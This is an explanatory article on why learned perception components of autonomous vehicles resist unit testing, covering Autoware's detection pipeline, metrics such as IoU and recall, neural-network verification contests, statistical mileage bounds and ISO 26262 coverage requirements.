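# Testing the perception and sensing modules of autonomous vehicles: why learned components resist unit testing and what is used instead

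## How a driving system perceives and what a unit test checks

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The software works out from sensor readings what surrounds the vehicle, chooses a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. Most developers divide this work between modules. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes four: sensing, perception, planning and control. Others build an end-to-end system, in which one trained model maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands.

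The sensing module is the software that receives, synchronises, filters and corrects raw data from cameras, radar, positioning sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The perception module turns those data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. Much of it consists of learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers from ten autonomous driving companies. Four of them said that their perception and prediction modules rely heavily on neural networks, while planning and control are typically conventional programs.

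### One pedestrian's path through the software

Suppose a person steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. In Autoware, an open-source driving system that began at Nagoya University in 2015, the data about that person pass through these steps:

| Step | Result for the pedestrian | Hand-written or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | One corrected cloud of lidar points | Hand-written |
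| Input preparation | Points sorted into a grid | Hand-written |
| Detection network | Candidate boxes, each with a class and a score | Learned |
| Post-processing | Fewer boxes, without weak or duplicate ones | Hand-written |
| Clustering, in parallel | A group of nearby points with a shape but no class | Hand-written |
| Tracking | An identity number and a velocity | Hand-written |
| Prediction | Likely future paths | Hand-written by default, with a learned option |
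| Planning and control | A trajectory, then steering and braking commands | Mostly hand-written, though learned planners exist |

Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* describes the sensing steps. A driver program decodes the lidar's data packets into points, each with a position, a reflectivity and a time stamp. Filters delete the points that fell on the car's own body and mirrors. A lidar sweep usually takes up to 100 milliseconds, and at 50 km/h the car moves 1.4 metres in that time, so it measures the first and last points of a sweep from noticeably different positions. The next step corrects for this by shifting each point according to the car's speed and rate of turn. Another filter removes stray points from rain or insects, and a final step matches the clouds from all the lidars by time stamp and merges them. Autoware's sensing module does not process camera images this way,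 and the perception software reads them directly from the camera driver.

The default detector is CenterPoint, a neural network. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which describes version 2.0.0, its standard model covers 76.8 metres in each direction with grid cells 0.32 metres wide. The network detects the centre points of objects. *Center-Based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, 2021) extended this approach from two-dimensional images to three-dimensional scenes. For each centre, the network outputs a rotated box, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. Because a person half a metre wide touches only a few grid cells, Autoware offers an optional short-range model with cells half as wide for small objects near the car.

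Hand-written code then processes the network's output. For another of Autoware's detectors, Autoware Foundation's *TransFusion for Autoware (lidar_transfusion)* states that gridding, removal of duplicate boxes and the score cut-off all run outside the network file. CenterPoint's cut-off is 0.35. If the network gives the person a score of 0.34, the code deletes the box as intended, and the detector misses a pedestrian even though the code has no bug. The score is also not a true probability. Autoware Foundation's *lidar_centerpoint*, the documentation of an earlier release, warns that the field named "existence probability" holds only the network's classification confidence.

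Another detection method may still pick up the person and pass the detection to the tracker. A conventional clustering program removes the ground from the point cloud and groups points that lie close together, without classifying them. These groups can start new tracks, although a filter first discards any outside the mapped lanes. For setups with cameras, Autoware's *Perception component design* also includes a method in which a network finds boxes in the image and code combines them with the lidar clusters.

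The tracker estimates where each known object should be by now, matches these estimates with the new detections, corrects the positions, drops stale tracks and starts new ones. It publishes its list of tracked objects ten times a second. If the person's position moves 14 centimetres between two lists, the speed is 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. The prediction module then estimates where the person will go next. Autoware bases this on the lanes in its map unless the user selects a learned model. It counts prediction as part of perception, whereas Tang and colleagues put it under planning. The planner chooses a trajectory that avoids the person, and the controller converts it into steering and braking. Learned components are starting to appear in planning too. Autoware's list of interfaces now mentions a diffusion planner, which generates trajectories with a neural network.

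Other systems mix the two kinds of software similarly. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) counted 28 learned models and about 621,000 lines of code in version 5.0 of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Some of that code corrects the models' output. For example, it discards traffic-light boxes with a negative area, and it can reuse a light's colour from a moment before when a network briefly fails to read it.

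### How examples set a network's behaviour

A neural network consists of many simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015).

An example with a single unit shows what the weights do. Its two inputs are the height and width, in metres, of a cluster of lidar points, and its weights are 1 and −2. A person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide gets 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7. A car 1.5 metres tall and 1.8 metres wide gets 1.5 − 3.6 = −2.1, which becomes zero. The unit therefore responds to people but not to cars. If the weights are −1 and 1 instead, the person's sum is −1.2, which becomes zero, and the car's is 0.3. The unit now picks out cars although the code is the same, which is why engineers say that the logic of a network is in its weights.

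A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights of a real detector. Developers start with recorded scenes and ground truth, the labels they take as the correct description of each scene. People usually draw these labels, or a more accurate sensor supplies them. The program feeds a scene to the network and measures how far the output is from the labels. A chip vendor's model card for CenterPoint, *centerpoint pointpillar*, lists two error terms, one for the class scores and one for the numbers that describe the box. Suppose the network gives a score of only 0.2 to the spot where a person stands and places the box 30 centimetres too far left. Both faults add to the error. The program then calculates how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this over many small batches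 of scenes until the average error stops falling. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like at any point. Developers then measure performance on a test set of examples kept out of training.

Autoware's developers trained the earlier CenterPoint release on about 28,000 lidar frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and 11,000 from the company TIER IV, going through them 60 times. Autoware Foundation's *METEOR*, a network that performs twelve driving tasks, has 54 million weights. Its developers used no human labels and generated the ground truth with software. Such labels are cheap, but the network can learn any systematic mistake in the labelling software, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal it.

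In his essay *Software 2.0*, the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the dataset and the network's layout are the real source code of a neural-network program, and that training compiles them. When the network fails on a rare case, its developers have no faulty line to correct, so they add labelled examples of that case and train the network again.

### The parts of a unit test

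For hand-written code there usually is such a line, and a unit test is the standard tool for finding it. A unit test is an automatic check that one small piece of code, run in isolation, gives the expected output for a chosen input. This one, in the programming language Python, checks a function that computes how far a car travels while braking:

```python
def braking_distance(speed, deceleration):
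    return speed ** 2 / (2 * deceleration)

def test_braking_distance():
    distance = braking_distance(20, 5)
    assert distance == 40
```

The unit is the function `braking_distance`, which runs without a car, a sensor or the rest of the driving software. The input is a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The last line compares the result with 40 metres, which the programmer calculated beforehand from the physics of constant braking. That figure is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) mentions other kinds of oracle: written specifications, the output of another program, a past version of the same program and inspection by a person.

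Driving projects contain many tests of this sort. Eclipse ADORe's *Unit Tests*, the testing guide of another open-source driving system, shows test files for angles, distances and polynomials. Such tests catch errors in new code and also protect old code against accidental changes, a purpose that Autoware's *Unit testing* states. A developer who breaks the braking function while tidying it up learns of the mistake within seconds.

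Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or functions that a set of tests executes. The test above executes the only line inside the braking function, so it covers the function completely. If the programmer adds a check that rejects a deceleration of zero, the same test takes only one of the two branches, and the coverage report will show that the other was not executed. High coverage does not guarantee that the code is correct. The wrong formula `speed * 10 / deceleration` also gives 40 for this input and would pass with every line covered. A second test at 10 metres per second would expose the error, because the right answer is 10 metres and the wrong formula gives 20. Neither test checks whether the tyres can deliver that deceleration on a wet road.

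### Scoring a detector

Developers measure how much a detector's box overlaps the labelled box, because an exact comparison like the one in the braking test would reject nearly every box. The usual measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two squares of 10 by 10 units are aligned except that one is shifted sideways by 2 units, they share 8 × 10 = 80 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 square units, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. For three-dimensional boxes, IoU uses volume instead of area.

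Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on a threshold that people choose. *PointPillars*, a model card for a lidar detector on AMD hardware, uses 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, so the shifted box would count as correct for a pedestrian and wrong for a car. The lower threshold for pedestrians makes some sense, because a 10-centimetre shift reduces the IoU of a box half a metre wide to 0.67, but reduces that of a 4.5-metre-long car box, shifted lengthwise, only to 0.96.

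After matching boxes to labels, the test counts missed and false detections. A missed detection is a real object that the system fails to report, and a false detection is a reported object that is not there. A badly placed box can count as both, because the box matches no label and the label matches no box. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. If a test set contains 100 labelled pedestrians and the detector reports 90, of which 80 match a label, then 10 detections are false and 20 pedestrians are missed. Precision is 80/90, or 89 percent, and recall is 80 percent. Raising the score cut-off usually reduces false detections but increases missed ones, so a single pair of figures describes only one setting. To avoid this limitation, AITHENA's *Model card IKA 092025* (2025), from a European research project,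 reports average precision, which averages the precision over 40 levels of recall.

These statistics describe a collection of scenes, and they can be meaningless when the collection is small. The *PointPillars* card gives results for ten samples that contained a single labelled cyclist. The average precision for cyclists was 0, 50 or 100 percent across repeated identical runs.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

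Precision and recall also don't measure what the car does next. In open-loop testing, the system receives inputs that it cannot influence. An engineer replays a recording of the person stepping off the kerb and compares the detector's boxes with the labels. If the detector misses the person for a full second, the car in the recording still slows down because its driver braked.

In closed-loop testing, the system's actions change what it senses next, usually because a simulator recalculates the scene after every movement of the car. The test can therefore show whether a miss lasts long enough to cause a collision. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the braking function gives a stopping distance of 19 metres. If the software fails to detect the person for half a second and then brakes at once, it has 23 of the original 30 metres left and the car stops in time. After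 a full second, it has 16 metres left and the car hits the person. At ten frames a second, an open-loop test would record five missed frames in the first case and ten in the second, but no collision in either. Open-loop tests are easier to repeat, though, and can use real sensor data, whereas closed-loop tests need surroundings that respond to the car.

The braking function has a formula that gives the correct output for any speed. No one has a comparable formula for finding a person at the kerb in a cloud of laser points, so developers train networks to do this. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) examined Autoware's official tests and found that, of ten modules, only perception and sensing had no runnable tests.

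## Why a learned detector does not fit the unit-test model

Nothing stops a programmer from testing a detector in the same form as the braking function:

```python
def test_pedestrian_at_kerb():
    boxes = detector(load_image("kerb.png"))
    assert best_iou(boxes, KERB_LABEL) >= 0.5
```

The test runs the network on one stored image, finds the reported box that overlaps the labelled pedestrian most, and passes if the IoU reaches 0.5. It is automatic, quick and unambiguous. There are several arguments, of varying strength, that such a test cannot do for a network what it does for hand-written code. Some concern whether the test is possible at all, and others only how much a pass shows.

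### No written rule for "pedestrian"

The braking formula has two inputs, whereas a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers. Simple rules for recognising a pedestrian fail quickly. For example, a rule that defines a pedestrian as any cluster of lidar points more than twice as tall as it is wide accepts signposts and rejects a person who crouches to tie a shoelace. Each exception needs another rule, and there is no end to the exceptions. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that developers use machine learning because they cannot state clear requirements for the task.

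A learned detector is hard to unit-test because its input is pixels, not because it is a neural network. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write down ten properties that the advice should have. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove such properties. Three of the programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the contest, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

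Another benchmark in the contest uses images generated from a physical quantity, the distance to a vehicle. One network generates a camera image for a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best programs proved 8 of 21 such properties and disproved 12. These results cover only images that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels.

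Partial rules are easier to write. For example, no box should have a negative width, and no pedestrian should be six metres tall. A unit test doesn't need a complete specification; the braking test used one input and one expected output. But without a specification, developers can't calculate the expected output for a new image or show that their chosen examples cover everything the detector has to recognise.

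### A label for every input

The expected output therefore has to come from a label, and each label is valid for only one image. Hu and colleagues estimate that labeling a typical training set of 100,000 images, with three independent labels per image and two seconds per label, takes 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours. Those labels only name what each image shows, and drawing a box around every object takes longer.

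Labels also involve judgement, whereas physics determines the correct result of a braking calculation. Whether a person's reflection in a shop window or a cyclist pushing a bicycle on foot counts as a pedestrian depends on the conventions in the labelling instructions. The same detector output can therefore pass under one set of instructions and fail under another.

The kerb test is still valid. Developers already pay for labels to train the network, and they can keep some of the labelled images back for testing. But the need for labels limits how many tests they can afford and how far they can trust each result.

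### Human performance as the standard

Hu and colleagues propose requiring that any change to an image that does not affect people's answers should not affect the network's answers either. This requirement avoids defining the object.

To make this checkable, they first built a scale for how much an image has changed, based on existing measures of image quality. It runs from 0, for a change that people cannot see or that improves the picture, towards 1, for severe degradation. They then found 954 of the 1,470 entries in a checklist of computer-vision hazards relevant to single images, and chose eight kinds of change, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and noise. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, the limit was the level at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. It was 0.84 for frost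 but only 0.48 for random colour shifts.

Two requirements follow from these experiments. Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on images altered within the human limit as on the originals, and checking it takes labels. Prediction-preservation requires the network to give the same answer before and after the change about as often as it does for barely visible changes. This can be checked without labels, so it works as a metamorphic test, which checks a relation between the outputs for two related inputs.

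None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues examined met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some failures were small, such as that of ResNet50, a widely used classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent under noise. The statistical uncertainty in that comparison was so large that a network would have needed to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass. Other failures were clear, such as that of a network for low-resolution images whose accuracy dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed. The label-free requirement also revealed that a network ranked second of seven for accuracy under image compression was the least consistent in its answers.

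The requirements are relative, which is their main weakness as a safety criterion. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier satisfies correctness-preservation although it recognises only one of three original images and one third of the brightened versions. Developers would have to add a minimum accuracy. They would also have to repeat the human experiment for their own cameras, because the limit for frost was 0.84 on one image collection and 0.61 on another with lower resolution. The experiments covered only whether an image shows a car, and Hu and colleagues leave detecting objects with bounding boxes to future work.

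Even so, this does address the missing specification by replacing a definition of "car" with a measured limit that a program can check. But the result is an average over many images, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether the detector should have found the particular person at the kerb.

### No parts with a meaning of their own

Programmers test small pieces of code so that a failure shows which piece is faulty. If the detector fails the kerb test, the fault could lie anywhere among its millions of weights, so testing the network's units one by one seems natural.

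The single unit described earlier, with weights 1 and −2, computed height minus twice the width because its inputs were a height and a width. In a trained detector, most units receive the outputs of other units, and the training program compares only the final output with the labels, so the values in between can differ without affecting the result. For example, if the unit's weights double to 2 and −4, its output for the person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide rises from 0.7 to 1.4. If the weights that the next units apply to this output are halved, those units get the same amount as before. Every detection then stays the same, but a unit test that expected 0.7 fails.

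Engineers can find out what a unit in a trained network responds to, but this does not give them a standard for testing it. Most inner units have no correct value against which a test could compare their output.

Developers can still test some parts of a learned detector. The code that multiplies and adds has an exact expected result for any given weights, so they can test it like any other code. The whole network's output also has a defined meaning, as does the output of any part that designers trained on its own labels. METEOR, the Autoware network that performs twelve driving tasks, has twelve such outputs. The smallest learned part that a developer can test is therefore usually very large, and a failed test reveals little about the cause.

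### Full coverage from one image

Written as code, a unit takes three lines:

```python
def unit(inputs, weights):
    total = sum(x * w for x, w in zip(inputs, weights))
    return max(total, 0)
```

A detector repeats the same arithmetic for every network unit, whether the weights pick out people or cars. A completely black image therefore runs almost the same instructions as a crowded crossing, and a coverage report for the network code will show close to 100 percent after one test image.

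Coverage is useful for hand-written code because the decisions are in the branches, so an unexecuted branch is an untested decision. This is why ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, includes coverage among its measures. A network's decisions depend on its weights and on which units give a positive output. The 300 units of a single ACAS Xu network could in theory form up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of positive and zero outputs, and each test input exercises one of them. Some researchers therefore count activated units instead of lines, a measure called neuron coverage.

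Ordinary code coverage is still meaningful for the code around the network, such as a loop that removes duplicate boxes or a routine that skips empty grid cells. For the network itself, it does not measure how thorough the tests are. The coverage figure can therefore be ignored there, but the test that produced it is no less useful.

### From one image to its neighbours

Two or three tests of the braking function are convincing because a programmer can read the code and see that one formula applies at every speed. Nobody can read a network this way, so a pass on one image gives no assurance about a slightly different one. Hu and colleagues show photographs of cars that ResNet50 misclassified after changes in contrast, focus or noise, although people still easily recognised the cars.

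Formal verification is the strongest answer to this problem. A verification program tries to prove a statement about every image in a region around a given one, usually local robustness. For an image x and a limit ε, local robustness means that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those in x by at most ε. If ε is 1/255, each colour value of each pixel can move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, that allows about 3⁸¹¹² images, far too many to test individually.

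The proof works with ranges instead. Take the unit with weights 1 and −2 again, with a person's height between 1.6 and 1.8 metres and width between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The lowest possible output is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the highest is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. The output is positive for every combination, so this one calculation covers infinitely many cases. If both measurements can vary by 30 centimetres either way instead of 10, the lowest output is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2 and the proof fails. In this case there is also a counterexample, a cluster 1.4 metres tall and 0.8 metres wide.

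In a network with many layers, simple ranges soon become too wide. If two units both output the same value x, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the two ranges alone place it anywhere between −1 and 1. The best programs track how each output depends on the inputs. Where that is not enough, they split the problem into cases, such as one where a certain unit is active and one where it outputs zero. Each split can double the work, so while some proofs take seconds, others never finish.

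Interest in these tools is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams, whereas 13 programs took part in 2026, including one that the AI system Claude Code wrote in two months and that came second. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five of the 30 benchmarks:

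| Task | Input | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 numbers | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection (simplified YOLOv2) | 52 × 52 image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classification with a moving camera | 32 × 56 image | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classification | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

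VGG-16 has 138 million weights, more than twice as many as METEOR, so the number of weights alone does not rule out verification. The size of the region and the kind of network also matter. The three traffic-sign networks have fewer than 2 million weights, nearly all restricted to the values 1 and −1, yet α,β-CROWN could not prove any properties for them. In 36 of 45 cases, it found altered images that changed the answer. Two of the three networks classify more than 95 percent of German test signs correctly, so high accuracy did not make them robust to these alterations.

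The detector in the table is much simpler than one in a car. Its designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2, an image detector, with a far smaller network. A full camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 770 times as many values as the smaller network's input. The property is also weak, because it requires only that at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above a threshold. It applies to the network's raw output, before duplicate boxes are removed. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on robust detectors, concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models because a detector outputs a varying number of boxes, which then go through a score cut-off and duplicate removal, while a classifier outputs a single label. A related technique, median smoothing, does give guarantees for both boxes and classes. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of an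 image and uses the median result, so its guarantee is statistical and applies to the smoothed detector.

### What a robustness proof leaves open

A proof of local robustness shows that a network gives the same answer for every image close to the original. If the network mistakes a person at the kerb for a signpost, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on all of those images. Somebody still has to label the original image to determine whether the answer is right.

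The other limitation is that the proofs cover only small regions. In the indoor benchmark, the networks have to tolerate camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. A pedestrian taking one step, or a cloud passing in front of the sun, changes the pixels far more than these proofs cover.

Developers can verify larger regions if they train a network specifically to be easy to verify, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six such networks. One of them, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255, classifies 83.5 percent of small test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer stable for 66.0 percent. For a network with the same layout but a tolerance of 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent, and an accuracy of 57.2 percent is too low for a pedestrian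 classifier in a car.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that "no useful classifier can be robust everywhere". If a picture of a pedestrian fades gradually into a picture of an empty road, the classifier's answer has to change at some point. The classifier cannot be robust for images around that point, so a counterexample there is not necessarily a defect.

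The verification programs can also be wrong. Many of them assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result close to the limit may not hold on a real chip. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the program NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers count a claimed proof as wrong if another program finds a counterexample that they confirm by running the network on it. If no program finds one, a false proof can go unnoticed.

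### How many clean frames are enough

Without a proof, developers can run many tests and draw a statistical conclusion. Suppose each frame has the same unknown probability p of a failure and the frames are independent of each other. The probability that n frames in a row all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

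(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the bound is therefore about 3/n.

A detector that processes 30,000 frames without a failure thus has a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. At ten frames a second, it could still fail as often as once every 17 minutes, or 3.6 times an hour. To lower the bound to one failure an hour, developers need 108,000 frames without a failure, or three hours of driving. In general, T failure-free hours give a bound of 3/T failures an hour. A bound of one failure in 10,000 hours therefore requires 30,000 failure-free hours, which contain 1.08 billion frames. At six seconds per frame, as in the estimate by Hu and colleagues, one person would need about 205 years without a break to label them.

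The evidence is weaker still because consecutive frames are not independent. The 30,000 frames cover only 50 minutes of recording. If a pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, the detector processes 50 nearly identical pictures, and if it passes on one, it will very likely pass on the next. Counting each group of 50 as one trial leaves 600 trials and a bound of 1 in 200 encounters.

Misses cluster for the same reason. A shadow or parked van that hides a person in one frame usually hides that person in the next as well. If misses were independent, a detector that missed one frame in ten would miss any given run of ten frames only once in ten billion tries. Because they cluster, a full second of missed frames, which led to a collision in the earlier braking example, is much more common than one would expect from the frame-by-frame rate.

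The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 22 million miles a year, so they would need almost 14 years.

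A finer comparison takes much longer. To measure a death rate to within 20 percent, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At the human rate, that means almost 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock find that the required distances range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years to drive. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

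Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, objected that crashes are a better measure than deaths, since driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. In his mailing-list post *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) calculated that about one million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, a distance a hundred cars could drive in a year. Martyn Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

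Bishop's point makes the statistics practical for common events, but Thomas's condition, which also applies to test frames, is hard to meet. The 3/n rule holds only for the kind of driving the frames came from, so thirty thousand frames without an error on sunny afternoons give no bound on the error rate in rain at night.

### After retraining

When a programmer changes the tracking code, the old test results for the unchanged braking function remain valid. Retraining a network can change all its weights, and each weight can affect the output for many different images. A detector that becomes more accurate on cyclists may therefore miss a pedestrian it used to detect. After retraining, all earlier test passes and robustness proofs are no longer valid.

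Unit tests are meant to be rerun, and a detector's tests can be too, because the labels describe the scenes and stay valid whichever network processes them. Rerunning 30,000 frames takes 50 minutes at the rate the car processes them, and less on faster computers. Proofs take longer, and the contest allowed up to six hours for the 18 properties of VGG-16.

Two problems remain after the rerun. First, a new version can be better overall and still fail on images that the old one passed. Suppose the old network passes 950 of 1,000 images and the new one passes 960, but the new one fails on 15 that used to pass. A rule that no test may ever break would block the improvement, so developers need thresholds, or a short list of cases that must never fail. Second, developers correct a failure by adding training examples chosen to resemble the failed image, so that image no longer counts as an independent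 trial in the 3/n rule.

Road mileage loses the most value as evidence when the network changes, because nobody can replay it on demand. If a developer installs a new network every month, the fleet of a hundred cars covers less than 2 million miles with each version. To add the miles together, the developer needs evidence other than the mileage that each version is at least as safe as the one before.

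### What a few labelled images can catch

A network lacks meaningful parts, so its inner units have no correct values to test against. This is the only argument that rules out unit tests in principle, and it applies only to those units. Without a specification, no set of tests can show that the detector recognises pedestrians in general. The other arguments leave the kerb test valid but make it weak evidence about safety.

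A small set of test images can still reveal faults that affect many images. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the red and blue values before they reach the network, and the detector then fails on 30 percent of the images it used to handle. With 20 independent test images, the chance that all of them still pass is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1 percent, so the tests will almost certainly reveal the mistake within seconds. If a fault affects only one image in 10,000, the same 20 tests have a 0.2 percent chance of finding it.

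## What safety standards ask of software units and learned components

A carmaker also has to convince people outside the development team that its software is safe. It usually bases its argument on ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions such as a software bug or a broken sensor. Part 6, which covers software, requires developers to verify and test each safety-related unit. If they leave a detector out of unit testing, the safety evidence is incomplete, even if the detector works well on the road.

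*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that ISO 26262 assumes sufficiently rigorous development will make software failures rare enough, rather than focusing on measuring how often they occur. Developers list the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, and set a safety goal for each. They break each goal down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts and test each part against its requirements. The result is a safety case, a written argument that connects every hazard to the evidence that the developers have dealt with it.

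The rigor required depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the level for the greatest risk. Developers choose the level by judging how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. For each level, the standard marks a method as recommended, highly recommended or neither.

### Three measures of coverage

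For unit tests, ISO 26262 lists three kinds of code coverage. This function, which decides whether to brake for an object, shows the difference:

```python
def brake_for(in_path, close, approaching):
    brake = False
    if in_path and (close or approaching):
        brake = True
    return brake
```

| Test | in_path | close | approaching | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
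| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and test 1 alone executes all of them. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the `if` condition is false, so it needs tests 1 and 2. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each of the three conditions changes the decision by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `in_path`, tests 1 and 3 only in `close`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `approaching`, and the result differs within each pair. Four of the eight possible combinations are therefore enough.

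If the programmer forgets `or approaching`, tests 1 and 2 still pass and give full statement and branch coverage, but test 4 fails.

ISO 26262 highly recommends statement coverage at levels A and B, branch coverage at B, C and D, and MC/DC at D. It sets no minimum percentage, but if coverage seems too low, developers have to add tests or justify the shortfall in writing. These coverage measures are of little use for a neural network, since a single image executes nearly all of its code.

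### Which ISO 26262 methods suit a network

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard, 34 of which concern units. They sorted these 34 by whether developers can use them on a learned component unchanged, after some adaptation, or not at all.

Most of the techniques that work unchanged, such as testing values at the limits of the allowed range, don't depend on how the component is built. Fault injection also works, because engineers can break links in a network or change weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs adapting because nobody can read the weights. About 40 percent of the techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no equivalent in a network. The highly recommended techniques that still work unchanged are mostly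 for the lower ASILs, so they are less useful for the highest-risk components.

The 40 percent figure does not measure lost safety. A network has no variable names, so it is no less safe when a rule against confusing them doesn't apply. The sorting behind the figure also rests on the judgement of three researchers, not on an experiment.

In the 2018 report, which counts 83 methods in Part 6, Salay and Czarnecki separated two causes of the problem: the missing specification and the unreadable weights. They calculated what share of the methods survives each one, giving a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaging over the four ASILs:

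| Component | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, but without a specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specified, but unreadable | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checks such as code inspection and formal proof. Unreadable weights rule out most of these checks but hardly affect testing, which is limited mainly by the lack of a specification. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods remain applicable to it.

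The standard lists five methods for unit testing. Salay and Czarnecki judged that developers can test a network's interfaces and its use of memory and computing time as usual, and can adapt fault injection. Developers can test against requirements only as far as they have been able to write them. The fifth method compares a design model with the code made from it, and Salay and Czarnecki rule it out for learned components. That seems too strict, because developers can compare a trained network with the converted version that runs on the car's chip.

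Failed tests create a more serious conflict. ISO 26262 allows a low rate of random hardware failures, but it treats every software error on a known input as one that developers can eliminate. Even if a detector has 99 percent recall, its developers know which labelled pedestrians it missed, and under the standard they would have to assess each miss as a serious failure, whatever the ASIL.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest that developers use a network only where they cannot specify the task. Developers can specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", as in Autoware's clustering program, but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". For the learned part, Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing down whatever rules are possible, such as a maximum height of 8 feet for a pedestrian, and specifying what the training and test data must contain. The height rule can also serve as a backup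 in the car. If the network classifies an object less than 8 feet tall with low confidence, the software treats it as a pedestrian.

These suggestions are for systems in which the network is one component among many. An end-to-end system has no separate units that developers could assign requirements to, and Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

### Hazards without a fault

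ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. For example, a detector that has not malfunctioned can still miss a pedestrian whose score is just below the cut-off. The absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

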